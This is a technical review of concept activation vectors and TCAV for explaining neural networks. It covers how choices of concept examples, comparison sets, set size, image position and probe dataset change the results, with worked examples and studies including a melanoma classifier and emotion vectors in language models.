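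Tětková and colleagues fitted CAVs with 200 images per concept and compared Wikimedia with Pascal VOC on five concepts. For four of the five, the Wikimedia classifiers were more accurate than the Pascal VOC classifiers, with each tested on held-out images from its own source. They attribute this to the variety of the Wikimedia images. The Wikimedia concepts may also be easier to detect because people who upload a picture of a bottle, for example, usually make it the main subject.

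The Wikimedia classifiers also worked fairly well on Pascal VOC images, with 73% to 97% accuracy in the later layers of a network trained to classify images. But the CAVs from the two sources had a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.5 (angles of about 78° to 60°). Changing only the comparison images gave similarities of 0.7 to 0.85. Classifiers can be accurate on both collections even when their CAVs differ, because many boundaries can separate cats from other things. Concept sensitivity, however, depends on the exact direction, so good accuracy on a second collection does not show that the two collections would give the same TCAV score.

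The breadth of the concept also matters. In the same network, CAVs for different kinds of fruit had an average similarity of 0.44, as did CAVs for different motor vehicles. CAVs for different sports averaged only 0.22, not far above the 0.10 for unrelated concepts. A "sport" CAV is therefore likely to depend heavily on the mix of sports in the set, so an analyst interested in cycling should collect pictures of cycling.

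### Generated images

With an image generator, the analyst can specify the background, lighting and viewpoint in the prompt. Astolfi and colleagues tested whether generated images can replace photographs. For 41 concepts, they made 200 images with each of three generators. They then compared the resulting CAVs with CAVs from 50 to 120 real images, using the last two convolutional layers of four image classifiers.

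The average cosine similarity was between 0.54 and 0.59, depending on the generator. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 for "honeycombed" but only from 0.16 to 0.31 for "cast iron". The prompts may explain part of this difference. The texture prompts specified a realistic close-up in which the concept fills or dominates the image, so the whole set shared close-up framing.

Astolfi and colleagues also used the *Visual-TCAV* method to measure each concept's contribution to a related class. Replacing real concept examples with generated ones changed this score by about 0.04 on average, up or down. Editing the concept out of the task examples had an effect of about the same size, lowering the score by an average of 0.03 with real concept examples and less than 0.02 with generated ones.

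They conclude that generated sets fail to reproduce the explanations from real ones. This is a good reason for caution, but real photographs aren't a perfect standard either. The two photographic collections that Tětková and colleagues compared gave CAVs that were even less alike, although the networks and fitting methods differed. A generated set may be no worse than a second collection of photographs. An analyst who uses either should check whether the result changes with the source of the examples.

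Generating a set of images took five to ten minutes per concept on one consumer graphics card, but checking the set takes longer. De Santis and colleagues generated 200 images each for concepts such as "pews" and "arches", using only the concept's name as the prompt, and then had to remove errors and artefacts by hand.

More careful prompts can reduce unwanted shared features. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) has a language model write captions in pairs, each describing one concept without a closely related one, and generates images from them. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) generates an image for each of 100 scenes per concept and edits it towards each of two opposites, so that the two versions differ only in the concept. In the simplified model, such pairs make p_j equal to q_j for every other feature, and only the concept remains.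 This requires accurate edits, and the researchers had to use other image generators for depth, size and position because their usual one often got these wrong.

### How many images are enough

The 30 images per concept in the dumbbell test are at the low end of common practice. Broden has about 50 per concept on average, according to Wenkmann and Garreau. For a difference of means, statistics gives a simple guide. With M concept examples and N comparison examples, all drawn independently, the expected squared error of the direction before scaling is

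V_c / M + V_r / N

where V_c and V_r are the total variances of the activations in the two groups. If both variances equal 1, then 50 concept examples and 500 comparison examples give 0.020 + 0.002 = 0.022. Ten times as many comparison examples would reduce this only to 0.0202, but doubling the concept examples would reduce it to 0.012. When concept examples are scarce, they are the main source of random error.

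Wenkmann and Garreau tested the effect of set size by drawing different numbers of concept examples from the same pool and keeping the procedure for comparison examples fixed. They used images, tables and text, as well as a model that combines images and text. Larger sets generally made the CAVs and concept sensitivities more stable. The stability of the TCAV scores, which depend only on the signs of the sensitivities, improved less predictably.

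Studies disagree about how many images are enough. De Santis and colleagues started with 120 images for "striped" and 75 for "steeple", then repeatedly drew smaller sets. With 30 images, the estimated contribution differed from the full-set result by less than 0.01 on average, and even five images gave a rough estimate. They suggest 30 to 50 images but note that they tested only two concepts in one network. Tětková and colleagues found that with 30 or 50 images, accuracy was fairly low and varied between layers for some concepts. Accuracy became steadier at around 200 images and was highest at 1,000.

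The studies measured different things and used different concepts. Pictures of stripes look much alike, as do pictures of steeples, while pictures of "sport" show very different scenes. About 50 images is a reasonable start for a simple texture, and a broad concept may need several hundred. The analyst can check whether a set is large enough by splitting it in half, fitting a CAV to each half and comparing the two CAVs.

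This check only measures random error. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a larger set can still represent the concept badly, and the generated images are an example. Astolfi and colleagues found that CAVs from separate samples of generated images agreed more closely than CAVs from separate samples of real ones, which they attribute to a lack of variety in the generated images. A very stable CAV can therefore be a sign that the concept examples are too similar.

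### Position in the frame

A convolutional layer's activations preserve where things are in an image. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, for example, outputs a 7 × 7 grid of positions with 2,048 channels each. If the concept always appears in the same part of the example images, the CAV can represent "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes".

*Explaining Explainability* detects this with spatial norms. The analyst arranges the CAV back into its grid and calculates the length of the part at each position:

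norm at (row, column) = √(sum over channels of v²)

This gives a small map of the positions that can influence the concept sensitivity. Where the norm is zero, the gradient does not affect the sensitivity.

To test the idea, the researchers built sets with the concept in only one part of the image. In Elements, they placed striped objects only on the left or only on the right. They couldn't move the objects in the photographs, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges. The norms were high roughly where the concept appeared and close to zero elsewhere. With unrestricted sets, the norms averaged over many CAVs were even across the map. Individual maps were still uneven because each CAV used different random comparison images, so it is better to inspect the average.

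The researchers then trained a network on classes that depended on position, including "striped triangles on the left". For this class, "striped" and "striped left" had high scores, while "striped right" often scored no differently from random CAVs. The same happened with "triangle". An analyst whose striped pictures all had their stripes on the right could therefore wrongly conclude that stripes don't matter to this class. Position also affected scores for photographs. For the ImageNet class "anemone fish", at least one concept scored above the baseline with one set in the middle-and-edges pair and below it with the other.

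The simplest remedy is to vary the position by flipping or cropping the concept examples at random. In the skin-lesion study, flipping made the classifiers more accurate but evened out the norms only slightly. Another is to average the CAV over all positions, as De Santis and colleagues do, which suits questions that aren't about location. Spatial norms don't work for transformers, a type of network without this fixed grid of channels. However, *Explaining Explainability* reports early evidence that transformers' scores also depend on position, though less strongly.

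### Sorting images to inspect a set

Kim and colleagues describe a quick way to see which features of a concept set the CAV reflects. The analyst runs other images through the network, calculates the cosine similarity between each image's activations and the CAV, and sorts the images by similarity. None of these images should have been used to fit the CAV.

When pictures of stripes were sorted using a CAV made from ImageNet pictures of "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, probably because many of the CEOs wore suits or ties. When a CAV for "model women" was used to sort pictures of neckties, the top three all showed women. Neither result would be obvious from the concept's name or the classifier's accuracy. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that accuracy is an unreliable check on a CAV, because classifiers can succeed by using features that merely accompany the concept.

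Sorting images by their similarity to a CAV can reveal a feature only if the images differ in it. To find out whether a "striped" CAV also responds to close-ups, the analyst should sort images of striped and plain objects, some close up and some at a distance. If plain close-ups rank above distant striped ones, the concept examples need more variety. Looking at images from the middle and bottom of the ranking also helps, since the top few are extreme cases.

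### Assembling and documenting a set

1. Write a definition that settles borderline cases, such as whether a single stripe counts as "striped".
2. List the features likely to accompany the concept, including background, framing, style and position. Choose at least two sources that differ in them.
3. Collect about 50 images for a simple texture and several hundred for a broad concept. Remove duplicates and any pictures of the class under test, and set some images aside for checking accuracy.
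4. Take 50 concept examples and 50 comparison examples at random and count how many have each feature on the list. Where the shares differ widely, replace, crop or flip images.
5. Fit CAVs to each source separately and to random halves of the full set. If the sources disagree much more than the halves do, collecting more of the same images won't help.
6. Inspect the average spatial norms and a sorted set of images. Make any changes before calculating TCAV scores, so that the expected answer can't influence the choice of images.
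7. Publish the list of files with the definition, sources, dates, search terms or prompts, generator versions, any cropping or flipping, and the number of images rejected and why.

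## Choosing the comparison examples

A CAV represents the difference between the concept examples and the comparison examples, so both sets define the concept. In the two-neuron layer, the concept examples average (4, 1) and the comparison examples average (1, 1), which gives the direction (1, 0) and a TCAV score of 0.75. If the analyst keeps the concept examples but picks new comparison examples that average (4, −2), the difference becomes (0, 3) and the CAV becomes (0, 1), at right angles to the old one. The gradient is still (2 − a₁, 1), so every task example now has a sensitivity of (2 − a₁) × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, and the score rises to 1.

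The concept examples might be striped fabrics, in a layer where one neuron responds to stripes and the other to fabric. They could be compared with plain fabrics, which average (1, 1) and differ only in lacking stripes, or with striped animals, which average (4, −2) and differ only in not being fabric. An analyst who used the animals and called the resulting CAV "striped" would be testing the concept of fabric instead.

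*Concept activation vectors* calls the choice of comparison population "rather arbitrary" and notes that earlier work had largely overlooked its influence.

*What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) studies a similar problem in models that process both images and text. The models had to infer a visual concept from one picture that showed it and a few that didn't. Given only one of these two kinds of picture, they reached a balanced accuracy of at most 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. A counterexample that differed from the positive picture only in the target attribute, such as another animal with the same texture and pattern, ruled out all the other attributes at once, while less closely matched counterexamples did so only in combination. By the same reasoning, the comparison examples for a CAV should ideally match the concept examples in everything except the concept.

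### Four kinds of comparison set

| Comparison examples | Meaning of a "striped" CAV | When they suit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images like the training data | More striped than a typical image | The concept examples look like the training data, and few random images show the concept | Differences in source or style enter the CAV |
| Random images from elsewhere | More striped than is typical of that source | The concept examples come from the same source | Neither set resembles the task examples |
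| Images labelled "absent" | Striped, not unstriped | One collection labels both presence and absence | Features that accompany the concept enter too |
| Images of a rival concept | Striped rather than, say, dotted | The question is which of several concepts matters more | The score says little about either concept alone |

The comparison examples are usually random images like the training data, and Wenkmann and Garreau define them as uniform draws from the training set. Some of these images will show the concept by chance. If a share q of them do, even a perfect detector cannot tell them from the concept examples, so the best possible accuracy with two sets of equal size is 1 − q/2. If 5% of random images are striped, for example, the limit is 97.5%, so the effect is small.

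Random comparison examples can work poorly when they come from a specialised collection, because many of them may show the concept. Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, used 823 images from derm7pt, a collection of skin-lesion photographs with expert labels. Of these, 690 showed dots or globules, which are small spots of pigment. If the comparison examples were drawn at random from such a collection, most would also show dots or globules, so a classifier for "dots and globules" could not be expected to exceed about 58% accuracy.

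Random images from outside the task data make sense when the concept examples also come from outside it. Tětková and colleagues compared Wikimedia concept examples with other Wikimedia images, and Pascal VOC examples with other Pascal VOC images, so both sets shared the general look of their collection and its effect largely cancelled out. Random noise is a much worse match for photographs. *Concept activation vectors* uses it in an experiment on the concept "blue", which is convenient for checking the theory, but blue pictures differ from noise in almost every respect.

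Using images labelled "absent" avoids comparison examples that show the concept. *Probing the Probes* trains each classifier on 50 Broden images that contain an object and 50 that don't. But images without a concept may also lack whatever usually comes with it. *E-TCAV* (2026) used portraits with and without a necktie, and found that "necktie" had a TCAV score near 1 for the class "non-blonde". The paper infers that the network lowers its "non-blonde" output when there is no necktie. However, most people who wear neckties are men, so the CAV may point partly towards "man". Comparing men with neckties to men without them would avoid this problem.

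### Relative TCAV

Kim and colleagues call the method *relative TCAV* when the comparison examples show a second concept. They proposed it because related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar CAVs, and comparing them directly makes the difference clearer. The analyst trains the linear classifier to separate the two sets of concept examples, and the resulting direction shows whether an image is closer to one concept or the other. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) also describes relative TCAV as replacing the ordinary comparison photographs with images of a specific concept.

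The method also works with more than two concepts. With "dotted", "striped" and "meshed", Kim and colleagues compare each set of images with the other two combined, so the comparison examples for "striped" are all the dotted and meshed images. They used relative TCAV in many of their experiments, including those on zebras and diabetic retinopathy. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) also compares each concept with all the others combined, using 100 to 300 images per concept. *ConEx* (2026) does the same with concepts that an algorithm discovered.

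A relative score is easy to misread. Let μ_s, μ_d and μ_r be the average activations of striped, dotted and random images. With a difference of means,

μ_s − μ_d = (μ_s − μ_r) − (μ_d − μ_r)

Before scaling, the relative sensitivity is the ordinary sensitivity to "striped" minus the ordinary sensitivity to "dotted". If these are 3 and 2 for every task example, the relative sensitivity is always positive, so "striped" scores 1 and "dotted" scores 0, even though both concepts raise the class output. If they are −1 and −3, "striped" still scores 1, even though stripes lower the output. A relative score ranks the concepts but doesn't show whether either raises the class output.

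With three texture concepts, some texture looks important for every class, even one that has nothing to do with texture. Each CAV points from the average of all the images towards the average of one concept's images. If the sets are the same size, these three differences add up to zero, and so do each task example's three sensitivities before scaling. Unless all three sensitivities are zero, at least one is positive and at least one is negative, so the three TCAV scores add up to between 1 and 2.

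Pfau and colleagues tested texture concepts on the class "great white shark", where texture seemed unlikely to matter, and TCAV gave a significant result in every layer they tested. They attribute this mainly to the significance test, but 60% of the results remained significant under a stricter one. It is not certain that the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks. Still, an analyst who wants to know whether texture matters at all needs an ordinary comparison set as well as a relative one.

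### Texture swatches against ordinary photographs

*TCAV for image classification for googlenet model*, a tutorial for the explanation software library Captum, uses a common set-up. The concept examples are 120 striped images from the Describable Textures Dataset, and the comparison examples are 120 random photographs from ImageNet. The tutorial tests the "striped" concept on 50 zebra photographs, using three layers of GoogLeNet and two random sets, and all six TCAV scores are 0.98 or 1.

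Most of the striped images are swatches, close-ups in which the texture fills the frame. Very few ImageNet photographs look like this, so a linear classifier can learn "swatch" instead of "striped". In the simplified model of shared features, suppose all the concept examples are striped swatches, while 5% of the comparison photographs are striped and none are swatches. The CAV then has a weight of 0.95 for "striped" and 1 for "swatch".

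High accuracy does not rule this out. The very accurate "striped" classifiers in *Explaining Explainability* also used examples from Broden, and a classifier that detected only swatches might have done just as well. Drawing new random photographs doesn't help either, because none of the new sets will contain many swatches. Tětková and colleagues regard the fairly high similarity between CAVs from redrawn random images as evidence of robustness, but this robustness is only to the choice of images within one pool, not to the choice of pool.

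Depending on the network, the zebra logit might fall as an image becomes more like a swatch, since swatches contain no animal, and this could hide a real effect of stripes. It might also rise and make stripes look more important than they are. The analyst can check for either effect by fitting a CAV for dotted or plain swatches against the same photographs. If these CAVs score as high as the one for "striped", that score may have little to do with stripes.

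Comparing striped swatches with other swatches is a more direct remedy. Captum also tests "striped" against "zigzagged" and "dotted", and "striped" again scores very high in all three layers. In the simplified model, "swatch" now has a weight of 0 and "striped" a weight of 1, but "zigzagged" and "dotted" have weights of −0.5 each, so the relative score could be high because zigzags and dots lower the zebra logit. The two tests are more convincing together, since the relative test rules out swatches as the explanation and the ordinary test involves zigzags and dots less.

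Another remedy is to avoid swatches. Lucieri and colleagues chose images with and without each concept from collections similar to the network's training data, rather than general concept patches. Pfau and colleagues say it is usually easiest to take concept examples from the network's validation images. For "red", they suggest the 100 images with the most intense red channel. They add that each concept in a comparison must have the same number of images from each class. Otherwise, a "red" set full of fire engines would give a CAV that points partly towards fire engines. For their own ImageNet tests, however, they followed earlier practice and used Broden textures.

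### A skin-lesion study

*Explaining Explainability* uses a melanoma classifier to show how much the choice of comparison set can matter. The researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to detect melanoma in ISIC 2019, a large collection of skin-lesion images. The network ranked a random melanoma above a random other lesion about 91% of the time. They modelled their experiment on an earlier study of skin-cancer diagnosis that used CAVs but did not make clear what the comparison examples were.

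The concept examples came from derm7pt, where experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts. Streaks, which are lines at the edge of a lesion, could be regular, irregular or absent. Lucieri and colleagues explain that regular streaks suggest a harmless lesion and irregular ones suggest melanoma. The researchers also labelled three possible confounders by hand: rulers, dark corners left by a circular lens opening, and dark rectangular borders. None of these is a sign of disease, but a network might have learned to use them. Each concept had 70 images, and 30 random draws of comparison examples gave 30 CAVs.

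With random comparison images, the classifiers for the medical concepts were 50% to 65% accurate, little better than guessing. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the researchers instead used images in which the concept was labelled "absent". The classifiers for the confounders reached 80% to 90%, which the researchers attribute to the simplicity of these concepts.

Random images may have caused problems partly because many of them showed the concept. In the derm7pt images that Lucieri and colleagues used, 47% had irregular dots or globules. If the random images had them at a similar rate, the best possible accuracy for that concept would have been about 76%. The classifiers scored well below that, so the concepts must also have been hard to detect.

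The TCAV scores nevertheless looked convincing. For many medical concepts they agreed across layers, and they were broadly the same with both comparison sets. Irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. From these scores alone, an analyst could have reported that the network reasons like a doctor.

The researchers then compared the CAVs with each other. Regular and irregular versions of a feature have opposite meanings, so their CAVs should point in opposite directions, or at least be less similar to each other than to other CAVs. With "absent" images as the comparison set, the opposites were often the most similar pair. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures (visible blood vessels) had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vascular structures, and zero or negative similarity with all the others. This pattern disappeared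 with random comparison images. The researchers suspect the opposites were similar because they shared a comparison set.

For example, suppose one neuron responds to blood vessels and another to their regularity, and their average activations are (0, 0) for absent vessels, (2, 1) for regular vessels and (2, −1) for irregular vessels. Compared with "absent", the directions for regular and irregular are (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6 because both point mainly towards the presence of vessels. Comparing regular with irregular directly gives (0, 2), which reflects only regularity.

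Sharing comparison images also makes two CAVs more similar through sampling error. A small comparison set is never perfectly typical, and whatever is unusual about it affects both CAVs. If two difference-of-means CAVs contained only random error and used the same comparison images, with all sets the same size, their expected similarity would be about 0.5.

The researchers concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores. Classifiers trained with the random images could barely detect the concepts, and CAVs trained with the "absent" images did not seem to represent them. The objection to the "absent" images is weaker, because 0.11 is a low similarity, and regular and irregular vessels share something that lesions without vessels lack. But regularity is what matters for melanoma, and these CAVs could not be relied on to distinguish it from the mere presence of a feature.

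In an earlier study of a different network, Lucieri and colleagues also compared images with and without each concept, and reported that the network used the concepts much as dermatologists do. Their conclusion may be correct, but the later study obtained similarly plausible scores from CAVs that its researchers did not trust. *Explaining Explainability* lists Lucieri and colleagues' study among those that could have benefited from checks on layers, entanglement (whether a CAV also responds to other concepts) and position.

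The confounder CAVs did better, with spatial norms that were high in sensible places, such as the corners of the image for "dark corners". For "dark borders", the norms were high mainly at the top, so the researchers refitted the confounder CAVs with images flipped at random, horizontally and vertically. Flipping improved accuracy and made the scores significant in more layers. The scores then suggested that the network is sensitive to dark corners, but they varied so much that the researchers call the evidence weak. For rulers, the scores still conflicted between layers.

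### Making the choice and spotting a bad one

The analyst can start by completing the phrase "striped rather than ...". If the answer is "dotted", relative TCAV is suitable. If it is "unstriped", the best comparison examples are images from the same source that lack the concept and match the concept examples as closely as possible in framing, subject and style. If it is "whatever is typical", random images are adequate if the concept is uncommon among them and the concept examples come from a similar source. When a feature has regular and irregular forms, the analyst should compare the two forms with each other and each form with examples that lack the feature.

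It is worth fitting CAVs with at least two defensible comparison sets, since agreement between them makes it less likely that the result comes from a quirk of one set. The skin-lesion study shows that agreement is not enough if the CAVs themselves are poor. Several warning signs are visible before the analyst calculates any TCAV scores:

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
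| Accuracy on held-out images is close to 50% | Many comparison examples show the concept, or the layer does not encode it | Count how many show it, then use "absent" images |
| Accuracy is almost perfect even in the earliest layers for a complex concept | The sets differ in source, framing or image quality | Take both sets from one source |
| Unrelated concepts from one source have similar CAVs | All of them differ from the comparison set in the same way | Compare the concepts with each other |
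| Opposite concepts have unusually similar CAVs | They share comparison images, or both CAVs mean "feature present" | Draw separate comparison sets and compare the opposites directly |
| Two reasonable comparison sets give very different CAVs | They define different concepts | Report both results and name the contrast, such as "striped rather than dotted" |

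## When concept examples and task examples come from different sources

One way to test the transfer assumption is to explain the same network with two different collections of images and compare the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this for three kinds of concept explanation, and all three changed substantially with the choice of collection.

### One network, two probe datasets

Their network was a ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on Places365 to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained it with ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), two subsets of Broden with labels for objects and their parts. They used 60% of each subset for fitting, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing.

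For the CAVs, they chose 32 concepts with a base rate (the share of images that show the concept) above 1%. They fitted a logistic regression for each concept in each collection, using the activations of the network's penultimate layer. The classifiers worked well, with an average AUC (the chance that a random image with the concept ranks above a random image without it) of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal.

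The two CAVs for each concept, one from each collection, were nearly at right angles. The paper's text gives an average cosine similarity of 0.078, and its figure gives 0.087. In the supplement, Ramaswamy and colleagues list all 32 values, which have a mean of 0.0875 and a median of 0.078, so the average in the text may be the median. The values range from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling", so even the most similar pair is about 75° apart. The layer has 512 activations, and two random directions in 512 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity between −0.09 and 0.09. Eighteen of the 32 concepts fall in that range. However, 29 of the 32 values are positive, so the two collections agree slightly.

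The second kind of explanation was Network Dissection, which names individual neurons after concepts. Of the 123 neurons that received a name from each collection, 60 had very different names according to the paper, and 69 according to the supplement. Neuron 239, for example, was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Only seven of the 69 neurons responded strongly enough to both concepts to explain why their names differed.

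Some of the 69 disagreements are mild. Two neurons are named "car" with one collection and "bus" with the other, and another is named "sea" with one and "boat" with the other. The collections also use different labels for the same thing. The ADE20k label for a bus is "autobus", so a neuron's score of zero for "bus" on ADE20k does not mean that it doesn't respond to buses.

The third kind was a linear model that predicts the network's answer from the concept labels alone. The top concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. "Dog" was important for a corn field with Pascal but not with ADE20k, and dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. The same scene can also look different in the two collections. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal on a bed, with little of the room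 visible, while ADE20k's show the whole room. This method doesn't use directions in the activations, so its results reflect what each collection contains and are not evidence about CAVs.

### What a cosine near zero shows

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that explanations hold only for images like those in the probe dataset. For TCAV, this conclusion goes further than their evidence. They compared the CAVs but reported no comparison of TCAV scores in the paper or the supplement, and two very different CAVs can produce the same score.

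*E-TCAV* proves that a single CAV in the penultimate layer can only score 0 or 1. If w is the list of weights for the class and v is the CAV, every task example has the same sensitivity, w · v, so the score is 1 if w · v is positive and 0 otherwise. Two CAVs for a concept therefore get the same score whenever w · v has the same sign for both, however different they are.

Suppose that stripes shift the activations of a two-neuron layer by (3, 0) in fabric pictures and by (0, 3) in animal photographs. The CAVs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0. If the class weights are (2, 1), the sensitivities are 2 and 1, and both scores are 1. Changing the weights to (2, −1) changes the sensitivities to 2 and −1 and the scores to 1 and 0. The cosine similarity is 0 in both cases, so an analyst cannot use it to determine whether the two scores agree.

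A rough calculation shows how little it settles. If the class weights pointed in a random direction, two CAVs separated by an angle θ would give sensitivities of the same sign with probability 1 − θ/180°:

| Cosine similarity | Angle | Chance of the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0875 | 85° | 53% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 67% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 90% |

If the network's final weights were random, the scores would agree little more than half the time at the average similarity that Ramaswamy and colleagues found. But the weights are trained, and a network that uses beds to recognise bedrooms may well respond positively along both "bed" directions, in which case the scores would agree much more often. The researchers could have checked this without new images by multiplying their existing CAVs by the final weights.

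Agreement between scores would not prove that the CAV transfers either. With the weights (2, 1), the fabric CAV gives the right score for animals only by luck, because adding stripes to an animal photograph doesn't change the first neuron. With the weights (2, −1), it would give the wrong score. The task examples determine which direction is correct, so some checks must use images like them.

The low similarities may also come partly from the fitting method. Suppose stripes shift the activations by (3, 0) in both sources. If brightness varies in the first source, a good classifier has weights close to (1, −1), as in the earlier brightness example. If some other variation in the second source raises one neuron while lowering the other, the best weights there are close to (1, 1). The two directions are at right angles, even though stripes have the same effect in both sources. A difference of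 means would give the direction (1, 0) for both sources.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used logistic regression, so the similarities they measured between CAVs reflect differences in how the concept shifts the activations, differences in the background variation, and sampling error. Sampling error could be considerable for the rarer concepts. At a base rate of 1%, the fitting portion of Pascal contains only about 60 positive images, and the classifier has 512 weights. Fitting CAVs to two halves of the same collection would have shown how much of the disagreement occurs even when the source is the same.

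Their experiment shows that CAVs from two reasonable collections are not interchangeable, even when both detect the concept well. It leaves open whether the network represents a ceiling differently in ADE20k and Pascal, and whether a TCAV test would lead to different conclusions. They also acknowledge that they tested each method in only one setting.

### Are the concepts harder to learn than the classes?

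Ramaswamy and colleagues raise a second doubt about probe datasets. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network first learned to recognise beds and then used them to recognise bedrooms. They argue that this makes sense only if beds are easier to learn than bedrooms, and that a correct explanation requires concepts that are easy to learn.

Linear classifiers trained on the activations of an ImageNet-trained ResNet18 detected Broden's concepts with a median average precision of 7.6%, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes. Average precision is high when the top-ranked images show the concept, and it was adjusted here as if every concept and class appeared in one image in 365. For a collection of bird photographs, the median was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

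They also explained ten scene classes with a method that splits a prediction into contributions from concepts, and looked at the five most important concepts for each class. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%.

The measure that gives the 7.6% figure is severe for anything this rare. For example, a classifier might find 80% of the images with a concept and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. Its accuracy would be 87.5% on equal numbers of images with and without the concept, but if only one image in 365 showed the concept, about 96% of the images it flagged would be mistakes. The comparison with classes is fair in this respect because the researchers applied the same adjusted rate to both.

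The comparison is less fair in another respect, because the class figures come from a network whose layers were all trained to recognise those classes, while the concept figures come from a linear classifier added to a finished network and sometimes trained on little more than ten positive images. Using activations from a Places365 network made no significant difference, but that network had not been trained on the concepts either.

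The inference also has a logical gap, because a concept can be harder to learn than a class and still contribute to it. A network can combine many unreliable cues into a reliable answer. Suppose it recognises a class only by a majority vote of 11 concepts, detects each one correctly 70% of the time, and makes independent errors. The vote is then correct about 92% of the time. The gain would be smaller in real networks, where errors are not independent.

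Concept classifiers must still meet the more modest requirement of good accuracy on held-out images, whether or not the class is easier to learn. The classifiers for those 32 concepts performed well, so poor learning cannot explain the low similarities between ADE20k and Pascal.

### Emotion directions learned from generated stories

Research on language models offers evidence about the effect on outputs, which the scene-classifier experiment lacks. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, it wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. The result is a difference of means, with the other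 emotions as the comparison examples.

The researchers found that features unrelated to emotion could affect the emotion vectors. To reduce this effect, they recorded activations on emotionally neutral text, found the main directions in which those activations varied, and removed those directions from the vectors.

They then applied the vectors, which had been learned from invented stories, to documents and conversations not used to fit them. The passages with the strongest activation along a vector illustrated the right emotion. The researchers also had the model choose between activities in pairs drawn from a set of 64, and used its choices to calculate a rating for each activity. Activation along the "blissful" vector correlated with the ratings at 0.71, and activation along "hostile" at −0.74. Adding the "blissful" vector to the activations for an activity raised its rating by 212 points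 on average, while adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

This is good evidence that something transfers, but other stories might have produced different directions. Sofroniew and colleagues say their vectors probably still contain some confounds from the dataset. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) rebuilt the collection with 205,200 new stories by the same Claude model and used them on a different model, Gemma. It limits its conclusions to emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction, excluding emotion in naturally occurring text.

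van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, changed the source of the stories. They studied two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and fitted emotion vectors in each with stories written by both. The main axis of variation among the vectors matched human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, with a peak correlation between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations. The second axis depended on the stories. Its correlation with ratings of arousal, or how activated a person feels, reached 0.41 and 0.45 in the two models with Gemma's stories but never exceeded 0.21 with Apertus's. An analyst who had only the Apertus stories could have concluded that both models barely encode arousal.

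The most direct evidence on low cosine similarity comes from models that process both images and text. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, fitted vectors for six emotions in three such models, using stories from three generators, two collections of real faces, and generated portraits and scenes. Within each model, they compared the vectors for the same emotion:

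| Sources compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Stories from two generators | 0.60 to 0.71 |
| Two image sources | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Stories and images | 0.15 to 0.31 |

They then added the vectors to the activations of new face photographs and asked the model how the person felt. In Qwen3-VL, vectors from face images raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 on average and lowered that of the other emotions by 1.43. Vectors from stories had similar effects in all three models, while random vectors of the same length had almost none. The face and story vectors therefore shifted the answer the same way even though they were 72° to 81° apart, which comparing cosines alone would not have shown.

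The result does not carry over directly to TCAV. Xing and colleagues moved the activations by half their typical length, while concept sensitivity measures the effect of a very small step. Their vectors were also differences of means with background variation removed. This may partly explain why their image sources agreed better than ADE20k and Pascal, although the networks and concepts also differed.

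Even in this favourable case, the source mattered. The vector for disgust was close to the one for anger in the face collection AffectNet, but closer to happiness in another collection, RAF-DB. Xing and colleagues suggest that the collections emphasise different visual forms of the same labelled emotion. If so, part of the mismatch comes from what the labels mean, and fitting the directions better would not remove it. Classifiers based on RAF-DB identified the emotion in 38% to 42% of AffectNet images, compared with 17% for guessing. Vectors from AffectNet's own training images reached 51% in Qwen3-VL, so changing the source lost some of the information but not all of it.

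### How closely the sources should match

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset similar to the network's training data, and they propose a way to measure the similarity. The analyst records the network's predictions on the probe dataset, then resets the final layer and retrains it on the same images to reproduce those predictions. The retrained layer should be able to do this if the probe dataset represents the training data well. It matched the original predictions 75.7% of the time with ADE20k but only 63.7% with Pascal. For a bird classifier and test images from its own collection, it matched them 89.3% of the time.

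This test is useful because it needs no concept labels. However, Pascal is about half the size of ADE20k, and learning 365 classes from fewer images is harder even if the images are equally suitable, so the analyst should cut the collections to the same size before comparing them. The result also describes a collection as a whole, and a collection that is poor overall may still be adequate for one concept.

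Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that few large collections have concept labels. Following the advice strictly would therefore exclude many concepts that only an expert, or a user with an unusual question, would think of.

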